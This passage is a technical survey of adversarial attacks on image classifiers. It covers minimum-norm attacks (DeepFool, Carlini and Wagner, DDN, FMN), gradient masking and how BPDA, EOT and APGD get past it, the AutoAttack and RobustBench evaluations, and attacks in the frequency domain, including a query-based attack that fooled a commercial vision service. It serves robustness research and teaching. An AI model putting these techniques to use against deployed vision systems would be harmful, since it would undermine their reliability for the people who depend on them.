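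With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong label. It divides the gap between that label's logit and the current label's logit by the length of the difference between their gradients, then steps toward the nearest boundary. The label with the second-highest logit isn't always the closest. For example, a label whose logit trails by 1 with a gradient difference of length 10 is 0.1 away, while one that trails by 2 with a length of 40 is only 0.05 away. Replacing the L2 formulas with their Lp versions adapts the method to other norms.

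Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest noise. Each step is the shortest one from the current image, but the steps together may not form the shortest path from the clean image. On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's noise averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 length, compared with 2.4% for the penalty method, and DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image instead of more than 50. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool needed 0.19%, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. The comparison with FGSM overstates DeepFool's advantage, because the researchers measured FGSM's sign noise in L2 and gave every image the same budget, which was large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

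### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the penalty method and tested its parts separately. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

with the constant on the loss, so the smallest noise now comes from the smallest c that works. The loss f is the margin by which the target label trails:

f(x') = max(largest other logit − target logit, −κ).

With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the third class as target, the margin is 2. With κ = 0, the loss is zero once the target's logit is the largest, and from then on the attack only minimizes the noise. With a larger κ, the attack continues until the target's logit leads by κ, so the model misclassifies the image more confidently.

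For the three-weight classifier, with the score as the margin, the best noise at c = 0.2 is (−0.05, 0.1, −0.025), which lowers the score only to 0.069. At c = 0.305, the best noise reaches the boundary and matches the L2 row of the table. Raising c further doesn't change the exact solution, because more noise would add to the size without reducing the loss. On a network, however, a large c makes the first steps of gradient descent mostly reduce the loss and do little to limit the size. Carlini and Wagner found on MNIST that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the noise became increasingly larger than necessary. They therefore used binary search to find the smallest c that worked. Their comparison of losses used 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each.

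That comparison covered seven losses. For random targets, cross-entropy produced noise about 25% larger than the margin loss did. Attacks using the same margin computed from probabilities instead of logits succeeded on only 44% of images. Carlini and Wagner explain that a loss based on the target's probability hardly changes near the clean image, so the constant c must be huge for the attack to make progress there, and it is far too large once the image nears the boundary.

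They apply a similar explanation to cross-entropy, but a later proof by Ozbulak and colleagues suggests the opposite. The gradient of the targeted cross-entropy loss is largest while the network is confident in the original label, and it shrinks only as the network becomes confident in the target. The noise is probably larger instead because cross-entropy keeps falling after the label has changed, so the attack keeps adding noise to make the network more confident in the target.

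### Keeping the pixels valid with tanh

The attack also has to keep each pixel value between 0 and 1. Clipping after every step can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel of the attacked image as

x'ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and optimise w. The function tanh takes any number and returns one between −1 and 1, so every w gives a valid image. A mid-grey pixel of 0.5 has w = 0, and a bright pixel of 0.9 has w = 1.10. Raising both by 1 gives 0.88 and 0.985. The same step in w therefore moves a pixel less when it is close to the limit.

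The attack is still additive after this substitution. Every pixel value between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one w, and although 0 and 1 themselves would need an infinite w, the attack can get as close to them as desired. It can therefore reach the same images as before. The size term still measures x' − x in pixels, not the change in w, so each image's distance from the original is unchanged. The substitution changes only the path the optimiser takes. In the tests with random targets, the margin loss gave noise about 2% smaller with ordinary projection than with tanh, so the substitution is more a convenience than the source of the attack's strength.

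### How small the noise became

Carlini and Wagner compared their attack with their own version of DeepFool. The figures are average L2 distances for the easiest wrong label on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for untargeted attacks on ImageNet.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though it never took more than a few minutes per image.

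Carlini and Wagner used a different size term for L∞ because the gradient of the L∞ norm involves only the largest entry of δ, so gradient descent shrinks that entry while another grows to take its place. They penalised every change above a threshold τ, and lowered τ by 10% whenever all changes were below it. On ImageNet, their average L∞ distance was 0.004 (about one brightness level) for untargeted attacks and 0.006 for random targets. On the easiest CIFAR-10 targets, iterated sign steps found slightly smaller changes, with an L∞ distance of 0.0078 against 0.0092 for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

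L0 counts changed pixels, so it has no useful gradient. The L0 attack starts from an L2 solution and estimates how much each pixel's change contributes to the misclassification. It fixes the least important pixel at its clean value and runs the L2 attack again on the rest, repeating these steps until the L2 attack finds no solution. On ImageNet, the attack changed an average of 410 out of 89,401 pixels to reach a random target label. JSMA, an earlier attack, adds pixels to the changed set instead of removing them. It searches over pairs of pixels and needed too much computation to run on images of that size.

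### Adjusting the budget during the attack

The search over c makes the attack slow because each value requires a new optimisation. Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) avoids this by controlling the size of the noise directly. It keeps an L2 radius and, in each round, takes a gradient step and rescales the noise to that radius. DDN then shrinks the radius by a small percentage if the image is misclassified and enlarges it otherwise.

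For the three-weight classifier, suppose the radius starts at 0.16 and changes by 5% per round. The best noise of that length lowers the score by 0.183, which is too little to change the label. The radius grows to 0.168 and then to 0.176, where the label changes, so the radius then shrinks. It keeps crossing the true distance of 0.175, and the attack returns the smallest noise that succeeded.

Fast minimum-norm (FMN) extends this idea to the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms. Until it crosses the boundary, it uses the tangent to estimate the remaining distance. It adjusts the radius by smaller amounts as it runs. Both methods need only one run of gradient steps.

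### A benchmark with equal computing limits

Papers introducing new attacks usually report that their attacks beat older ones, but the papers use different test conditions. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same limit of 2,000 passes through the network per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary steps. The limit counts both forward passes, which compute scores, and backward passes, which compute gradients. The researchers used five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, most of them defended. For fixed-budget attacks, they searched for the smallest budget that worked.

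The benchmark compares each attack with an imaginary best attack, which uses the smallest distance that any method found for each image. Suppose these distances are 0.1 and 0.3 for two images. Accuracy under the best attack is 100% up to a budget of 0.1, 50% between 0.1 and 0.3, and zero after that, so the area under the curve is 0.2. An attack that finds distances of 0.12 and 0.3 has an area of 0.21. An attack that never succeeds has an area of 0.3, measured up to a budget of 0.3. The score, called optimality, is the share of the possible reduction in area that an attack achieves. The attack with an area of 0.21 scores (0.3 − 0.21)/(0.3 − 0.2), or 90%.

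The two highest scores in each norm on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

| Norm | Highest | Second |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% |
| L2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% |
| L∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% |

APGD is a version of projected gradient descent that adapts its step size. Its targeted form tries several wrong labels and keeps the best result. PDPGD updates the noise and the trade-off constant together, and σ-zero replaces the count of changed entries with a smooth approximation. A fixed-budget attack such as APGD can match the dedicated minimum-norm methods when combined with a search over budgets, though in L2 APGD took 709 seconds and DDN took 278.

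DeepFool scored only 40.6% in L2, but it stopped after about a quarter of the passes that DDN used. The ranking is less informative about the Carlini and Wagner attack, because Cinà and colleagues had to run it for far fewer steps than usual to fit the limit. Nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the step length, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size.

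The choice of software could matter more than the choice of attack. In L1 on CIFAR-10, APGD's optimality fell from 90.9% to about 26% in another library, because that library defaults to five random starts instead of one, which used up the allowed passes. On ImageNet in L∞, one version scored 97% and another 39.1%, apparently because they used different losses.

Some of the people who built the benchmark also developed σ-zero and FMN, so independent replication would be useful. The code is public. Optimality measures only the distance from the best known result, so it won't show when every attack misses the smallest noise for an image.

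### How concentrated L1 noise has to be

The smallest L1 noise for a linear score changes a single value, which can leave a conspicuous dot. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested how much less effective an attack becomes when the L1 budget stays the same but the change to any one value is capped.

For the three-weight classifier, a cap of 0.15 rules out the noise (0, 0.2, 0), and clipping it to (0, 0.15, 0) leaves the label unchanged. The attacker can instead spread the noise as (−0.1, 0.15, 0), which reaches the boundary with an L1 norm of 0.25, a quarter more than without the cap. A real image has thousands of other values to spread the noise over, so the cap should increase the L1 norm by less.

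Shirian and colleagues ran the L1 attacks APGD, FMN and SLIDE on undefended networks, in 18 combinations of attack, network and image set. In every combination, a cap of 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the uncapped success rate. The median peak change fell by 80%, and the effective number of changed values, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², nearly tripled. This number is 1 for noise that changes a single value, such as (0, 0.2, 0), and 3 for noise that changes three values equally.

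On a CIFAR-10 network with a cap of 16/255, FMN succeeded on about 92% of images when it enforced the cap throughout the attack, but on only 3.8% when the researchers clipped the finished noise to the cap.

The retention figures depend on how good the uncapped attack was. On one ImageNet transformer, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped solution is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack must have missed noise that would have worked. Adversarially trained networks gave mixed results. On two networks trained against L∞ noise, APGD kept less than 95% of its uncapped success rate under every cap tested. In a separate comparison by eye, Duhme and colleagues noticed that APGD's L1 noise was concentrated on the main object more than another algorithm's noise was. They also noticed that adversarial training largely removed this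 difference.

### A size penalty inside a fixed budget

Attackers can also combine the two forms of the problem. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, kept a fixed L∞ budget for transfer attacks but added a penalty λ‖δ‖∞ to the objective. Gradient descent handles such a penalty badly, as Carlini and Wagner had found. Dai and colleagues used the identity

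λ‖δ‖∞ = the largest value of δ·z over all z with ‖z‖₁ ≤ λ.

Their method keeps a second list, z, called the dual variable. In each round, it subtracts z from the attack direction and projects the noise into the budget. It then updates z from the new noise and projects z into its own L1 limit. If an entry of the noise stays large, an opposing entry builds up in z and pulls it back.

With a budget of 16/255, the penalty slightly raised the success rate of six out of seven existing attacks and lowered that of the seventh by less than half a percentage point. It also reduced LPIPS, a perceptual distance, by an average of 17%. The largest change to a pixel usually stayed at the budget, so Dai and colleagues suggest that the penalty works by reducing the number of pixels at the limit. They tuned λ separately for each attack, and their success rates include the surrogate network as well as seven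 targets. They state that the L∞ penalty had the highest success rate of the three they tried, but they report 44.6% for an L2 penalty and 44.2% for L∞. The L∞ penalty scored better on most measures of image quality.

Their results also show why comparing attacks at one budget can mislead. At 16/255, plain projected gradient descent left cleaner images than stronger transfer attacks but succeeded only 32% of the time. The stronger attacks needed much smaller budgets to reach 32%, and their images were then cleaner than those from projected gradient descent.

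## How the search for noise fails and how it is checked

An attack can fail to change an image's label either because no noise within the budget would change it or because the attack missed noise that would. The result looks the same in both cases. Suppose one attack leaves 60 of 100 images correctly classified, and a second attack changes the label on 15 of those 60. Robust accuracy is then at most 45%, and a third attack could lower that figure but not raise it.

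A common reason the search misses adversarial noise is gradient masking, where the model's gradients don't help find adversarial images even though such images exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studied defences that mask gradients by design.

### A loss that has gone flat

For a model with two classes, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the pixels is

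(1 − p) · (gradient of the wrong logit − gradient of the correct logit),

where p is the probability of the correct class. If the correct logit leads by 20, p differs from 1 by only e⁻²⁰/(1 + e⁻²⁰), or about 2×10⁻⁹, and every entry of the gradient shrinks by that factor.

With exact arithmetic, projected gradient descent would still work when the gradient is very small, because a sign step has the same length whatever the gradient's size. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so very small gradient entries can round to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so those pixels don't change.

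*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 network on which almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing all the network's logits by the same constant, which leaves every predicted label unchanged, made the same attack far more effective. For example, dividing a logit gap of 20 by 10 raises the factor 1 − p from 2×10⁻⁹ to 0.12.

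A margin loss, the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, has no such factor in its gradient. But its gradient still grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits, so extreme rescaling could in principle mask it too. Croce and Hein therefore divided the margin by another difference of logits and called the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = (largest wrong logit − correct logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

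If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −0.5. Multiplying the logits by ten doesn't change the DLR loss, but it lowers the cross-entropy from 0.41 to about 0.00005.

On 43 networks trained against L∞ noise, average robust accuracy was 54.0% when the attack used the cross-entropy loss, 49.5% when the same attack used the margin loss and 48.5% when it used the DLR loss. The gap was much larger for some networks, including one that was 89.5% accurate with cross-entropy and 0.5% accurate with DLR.

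### Steps without a usable gradient

Some defences process the image before classifying it, in ways that have no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth. Values of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so the derivative is zero, even though 0.56 would become 0.6.

Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence in the forward pass, which computes the scores. In the backward pass, which computes the gradient, it replaces the step that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth function that gives similar results. For rounding, that function can simply return its input, so the attack takes the classifier's gradient at the rounded image and applies it to the original one. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more iterations. The real defence has to stay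 in the forward pass, because using the approximation in both passes made the attack useless against one defence and many times weaker against another.

Athalye and colleagues tried BPDA on thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The designers had reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the encoding alone, with an L∞ budget of 0.031, and BPDA reduced this to zero. With adversarial training added, accuracy fell from a claimed 80% to 30%, below the 47% they measured for PGD training without the encoding. The encoded network apparently did worse because it had trained against a weak attack.

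Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence runs a long loop of computation, as some purification defences do. BPDA avoids differentiating through the loop.

### Random defences

A defence that resizes the image at random, or switches off random parts of the network, has a different gradient each time it runs. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is 3 in half of the runs and −1 in the other half. Its average is 1, so the attacker should brighten the pixel, but a single run gives the wrong direction half the time. The average of ten runs is negative only about 5% of the time.

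Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses this average at every step. It relies on the fact that the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients:

∇E[L(c(t(x)), y)] = E[∇L(c(t(x)), y)],

where t is a random transformation and E the average over its possible values. *Adversarial Patch* had optimised its sticker over random positions, sizes and angles on the same principle.

One defence randomly resized and padded ImageNet images. Its designers attacked it with a small, fixed set of resizings and paddings, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they considered an attack over more of them computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT instead and reduced accuracy to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten runs.

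Croce and Hein later ran nine tests of randomised defences. In three, they averaged 20 gradients per step. In the other six, the randomness had so little influence that they attacked without averaging. Robust accuracy was below the published figure in all nine, and more than 10 percentage points below it in seven.

### Steps that are too long, too short or too few

An attack can also miss adversarial noise because its steps are too large or too small, even when the gradient is correct. Suppose the loss for one pixel is highest at a change of 0.03. With a fixed step of 0.02, the attack goes from 0 to 0.02 to 0.04, then alternates between the last two values. Ten steps of 0.001 would take it only to 0.01.

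Croce and Hein concluded that the number of rounds is a poor indicator of an attack's strength. They ran PGD for 1,000 rounds with a range of fixed step sizes, and the loss usually levelled off after a few rounds. Very small steps delayed the plateau but gave no better results in the end.

Their alternative, APGD, starts with a step of twice the budget and halves it when progress stalls. It also carries over part of the previous movement, so that one misleading gradient has less effect. In a run of 100 rounds, APGD checks its progress after rounds 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step in either of two cases:

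- Fewer than 75% of the rounds since the last check raised the loss.
- The step stayed the same at the last check, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

After halving the step, APGD returns to the best noise it has found. It explores the whole budget in a long first stage, then refines the best result in shorter stages. The attacker chooses only the number of rounds.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on the 43 networks. With the DLR loss, APGD did better than the best of the six on 35 networks. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, where a very large fixed step worked best.

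### Warning signs and the 2018 audit

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack has failed because of masked gradients:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't succeed on every image. With no limit on the noise, the attacker could replace the image altogether.
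- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

Thermometer encoding showed the second of these signs in its designers' own tests. Adversarial images made on another network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

The list comes from an audit of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. None of the nine had a mathematical proof of its claimed resistance to white-box attacks. Seven depended on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets set in the original papers. Under attack, the six had at most 9% accuracy when used without adversarial training. The seventh, which uses a generative model to clean up handwritten digits, had 55%. The two defences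 that didn't mask gradients were PGD training and a variant of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce their accuracy below the claimed level.

### AutoAttack

The audit required a new attack for almost every defence. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning, so they combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack.

1. APGD with cross-entropy runs once for 100 rounds and aims for any wrong label.
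2. APGD with a targeted form of DLR runs for 100 rounds on each of the nine wrong labels with the highest logits. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong labels, and on ImageNet they are nine out of 999.
3. FAB looks for the smallest noise that changes the label, using a tangent approximation of the boundary much as DeepFool does. It tries the same nine labels. Its noise counts only if it fits the budget.
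4. Square Attack uses no gradient. It proposes random changes in square blocks, keeps those that help and stops after 5,000 queries to the model.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The table shows the robust accuracy, in per cent, of four CIFAR-10 networks. The first is Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network.

| Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published claim |
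|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

On the PGD-trained network, the results of the three gradient attacks are within half a point of each other. On the network with 79.3% clean accuracy, FAB found no adversarial examples, and random search did better than any gradient attack, which is one of the warning signs.

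For 48 of 49 networks without randomness, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them. For the remaining network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of an evaluation that had restarted PGD 180 times. Targeted DLR was the most dependable component, staying within 12 points of the best attack on every network, while cross-entropy was as much as 89 points behind.

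Croce and Hein chose the four attacks in AutoAttack by hand and offered it only as a minimum test for new defences. It has since become the usual test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaced the choice by hand with an automatic search for a good combination of attacks. Some researchers run only part of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, which posed no threat to the networks being tested, and used a quarter of the test images. Its accuracy figures were about half a point too high.

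### The leaderboards in 2026

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a set of public leaderboards based on AutoAttack. They accept a defence only if it generally has non-zero gradients and uses no randomness or optimisation loop, because defences that break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder. They also invite attacks designed for a particular defence and rank each network by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

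The top RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 is a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, whose training data included 300 million synthetic images. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. An ordinary network on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

The second entry shows that AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. *MeanSparse* (2024) added an operation to the leading network that removes small variations of its internal values around their mean. The modified network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which the paper claimed as a record. But removing small variations creates flat regions, much as rounding does, and APGD with BPDA lowered the score to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's 73.71%.

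*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a MeanSparse version of Swin-L, a vision transformer, as the most robust ImageNet model for an L∞ budget of 4/255. It has 62.12% robust accuracy, compared with the previous record of 59.56%. Its clean accuracy is 78.80%, which is 12.2 points below that of the best ordinary ImageNet model. Bunzel uses only AutoAttack results, both for this ranking and for placing MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet gain may not hold under BPDA either.

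Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboards may lag behind the best current defences. Recent work has done more to check the evaluation methods than to improve the top scores. *Auto-ART* (2026) screens a model for masked gradients before the main attacks, partly by comparing white-box with black-box results. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns against trusting ready-made attack software without validating it, particularly where safety or regulation depends on the result.

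The leaderboards cover L∞ and L2 noise, but other norms have their own difficulties. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) found that gradient masking is common in attacks with an L0 budget and attributed this to the shape of the budget. If only one value may change, (0.4, 0, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0) are both within the budget, but the point halfway between them, (0.2, 0.2, 0), is not, because it changes two values. A small gradient step can therefore lead outside the budget, and projection may undo the step. Like AutoAttack, the paper's remedy combines a gradient attack with a black-box one.

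### The same failures with other parameters

An attack that optimises a blur kernel or a flow field still relies on the pixel gradient, so if a saturated loss makes that gradient zero, the gradient for the parameters θ is also zero. Rounding or random resizing in the defence also makes the gradients misleading for both additive and non-additive attacks. Margin losses, BPDA and EOT help with these problems in both cases.

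The function T can add problems of its own. For example, the position of a patch has no useful gradient even when the model is undefended. If T includes a long generative process, gradients may vanish or explode inside the attack itself.

Step sizes are harder to choose because the entries of θ can have different units. A step of 0.01 is large for a kernel weight of 0.04 but negligible for a displacement measured in pixels. APGD sets its first step from a single budget, so an attacker who varies several kinds of parameter needs a separate scale for each. AutoAttack can't replace an attack that varies these parameters, because all four of its components search for noise within a norm bound.

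Attacks that need no gradient are often easier to run on θ than on pixels, because θ can have very few entries. For instance, an attacker can try a grid of rotation angles, but a grid over 3,072 pixel values would be impossibly large. However, a failed attack is harder to diagnose, because one of the five warning signs no longer applies. A rotation attack may fail on some images even when its search is perfect, because rotating an image, unlike adding unlimited noise, can't turn it into every other image.

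## Changing frequency and wavelet coefficients

A picture can be described by a list of pixel values or by a list of coefficients, each giving the strength of a pattern such as a wave or an edge. An attacker can change the coefficients and convert the result back into pixels. With the usual conversions, adding noise to the coefficients is still an additive attack, though a limit on the coefficient noise allows different pixel changes than a limit on the pixel noise. Attacks that round the coefficients, pass them through a logarithm or multiply the pixels are not additive in this sense.

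### Sums, differences and waves

The Haar transform is the simplest wavelet transform. It replaces two neighbouring pixels with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2:

a = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and d = (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

The pixels (0.6, 0.4) become a = 0.707 and d = 0.141. Applying the same operation to a and d recovers the pixels, since x₁ = (a + d)/√2 and x₂ = (a − d)/√2. The coefficient a is low-frequency because it measures the brightness the two pixels share, and d is high-frequency because it measures how abruptly the brightness changes. Dividing by √2 preserves the Euclidean length, so the squares of the pixels and the squares of the coefficients both add up to 0.52. Linear transforms that preserve length are called orthonormal.

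The Haar transform splits an image into blocks of two by two pixels. For each block, it computes half the sum of the four pixels and three half-differences, called detail coefficients, which measure horizontal, vertical and diagonal changes. The sums form a smaller version of the image, called the approximation, and the transform can be run again on that. In *T-MLA*, Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues (2025) ran it three times on images of 768 by 512 pixels, which left an approximation of 96 by 64 and nine bands of detail at three scales. In natural images, most detail coefficients are close to zero.

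The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG files use, writes a picture as a sum of cosine waves. For two pixels, it gives the same a and d as the Haar transform. They differ on longer rows because each wave runs along the whole row, while most Haar differences cover only part of it. For the row (0, 0, 0, 1), the DCT coefficients are about 0.50, −0.65, 0.50 and −0.27. The Haar coefficients are 0.50 and −0.50 for the whole row, 0 for the left pair and about −0.71 for the right pair. The bright pixel therefore affects all four DCT coefficients but not the Haar coefficient for the left pair. JPEG limits each wave to a small area by dividing the picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels.

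### Why coefficient noise is pixel noise

Let W be the transform and W⁻¹ its inverse. Both are linear, so transforming a sum gives the sum of the transforms. If an attacker adds noise n to the coefficients, the new image is

W⁻¹(Wx + n) = W⁻¹Wx + W⁻¹n = x + W⁻¹n.

The term W⁻¹n is pixel noise that doesn't depend on the picture. For example, adding 0.1 to d brightens the first pixel by 0.071 and darkens the second by 0.071, whatever their values were. Conversely, any pixel noise δ corresponds to the coefficient noise Wδ, so without a budget the two attacks can produce exactly the same images.

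Kalmykov and colleagues give this derivation as their reason for seeking a non-linear way to change wavelet coefficients. Defenders rely on the same identity. *Feature Distillation* (2018) splits the DCT coefficients of an attacked image into those of the original image and those of the noise, then tries to remove the noise by rounding.

### A different budget and a different step

If W is an orthonormal transform and g is the pixel gradient, then by the chain rule the gradient for the coefficients is Wg. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) derives this for the DCT. The steepest L2 step on the coefficients is ε·Wg/‖Wg‖₂. Because W preserves length, the L2 budget is the same for coefficients and pixels, and converting this step back to pixels gives the ordinary L2 step, ε·g/‖g‖₂.

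The sign step does change when it is taken on the coefficients instead of the pixels. If the pixel gradient is (0.9, 0.1), the gradient for (a, d) is (0.71, 0.57). Both entries are positive, so a sign step raises both coefficients by ε. This raises the first pixel by 1.41ε and leaves the second unchanged, whereas a sign step on the pixels raises both by ε. The table compares these steps with an L2 step of the same length.

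| Step | Change to pixels | Change to coefficients | Rise in loss on the tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step on pixels | (ε, ε) | (1.41ε, 0) | 1.00ε |
| Sign step on coefficients | (1.41ε, 0) | (ε, ε) | 1.27ε |
| L2 step | (1.41ε, 0.16ε) | (1.10ε, 0.88ε) | 1.28ε |

The coefficient step raises the loss more than the pixel sign step here, but it exceeds a pixel L∞ budget of ε. Shrunk to fit that budget, it raises the loss by only 0.9ε. Its advantage at equal length also depends on the gradient. With a pixel gradient of (0.6, 0.5), the sign step on the coefficients again changes only the first pixel and raises the loss by 0.85ε, compared with 1.10ε for the pixel sign step.

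For two pixels, a limit of ε on both Haar coefficients, a and d, allows any pixel noise with |δ₁| + |δ₂| ≤ √2ε, so an L∞ budget on the coefficients is the same as an L1 budget on the pixels. With more pixels, the budget becomes a rotated cube that matches none of the four usual norms. In a block of two by two pixels, a single pixel can change by up to 2ε if all four coefficients change it in the same direction.

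An attacker can also optimise the coefficients while still limiting how much the pixels change. Like Carlini and Wagner's use of tanh, this changes only the path the search takes.

The L2 step stays the same only if the transform is orthonormal. Suppose the attacker instead uses the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 and the difference x₁ − x₂. If the gradient with respect to the pixels is (0.9, 0.1), the steepest L2 step on the average and difference changes the pixels in a ratio of 3 to 2, while the steepest L2 step on the pixels changes them in a ratio of 9 to 1.

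### Noise from one frequency band

A stricter budget forbids any change to some coefficients. If an attacker may change only a, both pixels have to move by the same amount, and the gradient (0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.5, 0.5). The best noise of L2 length ε then raises the loss by 0.71ε instead of 0.91ε. An unrestricted attack can also use band-limited noise, so the restriction can't improve the best possible result on a given model. It can still help if it makes good noise easier to find or more likely to transfer to other models.

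Guo and colleagues restricted the Carlini and Wagner attack to the lowest DCT frequencies in each direction. Without this restriction, the attack optimized 150,528 values.

| Share of frequencies kept in each direction | Numbers to choose | Mean squared change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 0.000028 | 100% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 0.000069 | 100% |
| 1/16 | 588 | 0.000161 | 95.5% |
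| 1/32 | 147 | 0.000156 | 56.0% |

The attack still succeeded on every image when it used one sixty-fourth of the numbers. The mean squared change was 2.5 times as large, so the L2 norm of the noise was about 1.6 times as large.

The smaller space is most useful to an attacker who can only send images to a model and read its outputs. One such method, the boundary attack, starts from random noise that the model already misclassifies and moves it gradually toward the clean image. In each round it adds a random change, moves a little closer and keeps the result only if the model still misclassifies it, so each rejected change wastes a query. Guo and colleagues restricted the random changes to low frequencies, and more of them succeeded. The attack then needed a median of about 1,000 queries to reach an imperceptible change on an ImageNet network, a quarter of the usual number. It also fooled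 Google's Cloud Vision service with about 1,000 queries.

This result may arise because low frequencies are special or because any smaller search space helps. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested these explanations by restricting noise to the same number of low, middle, high or randomly chosen DCT frequencies. With 128 of the 299 frequencies in each direction, an attack could use about 18% of the coefficients. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures using an iterated sign attack with momentum. Low-frequency noise did better than the other three kinds in every setting, so a smaller search space can't be the whole explanation.

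Low-frequency noise beat unrestricted noise mainly when the target had a defence. Against an adversarially trained network, it succeeded more often in single-step attacks and in targeted ten-step attacks. It did not help in untargeted ten-step attacks, where unrestricted noise already succeeded consistently. Against an undefended network, low-frequency noise was less effective than unrestricted noise, and it transferred no better between undefended networks. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defences of the time had mostly removed weaknesses outside the low frequencies.

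Two other findings fit this explanation. In *Trans-defense*, Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025) found that the noise in their attacked images lay mostly in the high-frequency wavelet bands. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) found that noise computed on an adversarially trained ImageNet network had more of its energy in the low frequencies than noise computed on an ordinary one.

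The effect didn't carry over to small images. Sharma and colleagues found that unrestricted noise with a budget of 8/255 succeeded on 54.6% of images against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The rate fell to 37.0% when they restricted the noise to the lowest 8 of 32 frequencies in each direction, and to 26.5% with the lowest 4. They suggest that an image of 32 by 32 pixels has too narrow a range of frequencies for the restriction to help.

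On ImageNet, the low-frequency noise was also easier to see. At 16/255, the competition limit used in the tests, people could see the smooth patterns, although the objects were still recognisable.

*Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses the opposite band, with a constraint that preserves the low frequencies and confines the perturbation to the high ones to make it harder to see. In the two-pixel example, this would mean holding a fixed and changing only d, so that one pixel brightens as much as the other darkens. The attack targets the similarity between the network's internal representations of images, because an attack on the class scores depends on a fixed list of classes. It was tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and three public online services. By four measures of image quality, its changes were less visible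 than those of the best earlier methods.

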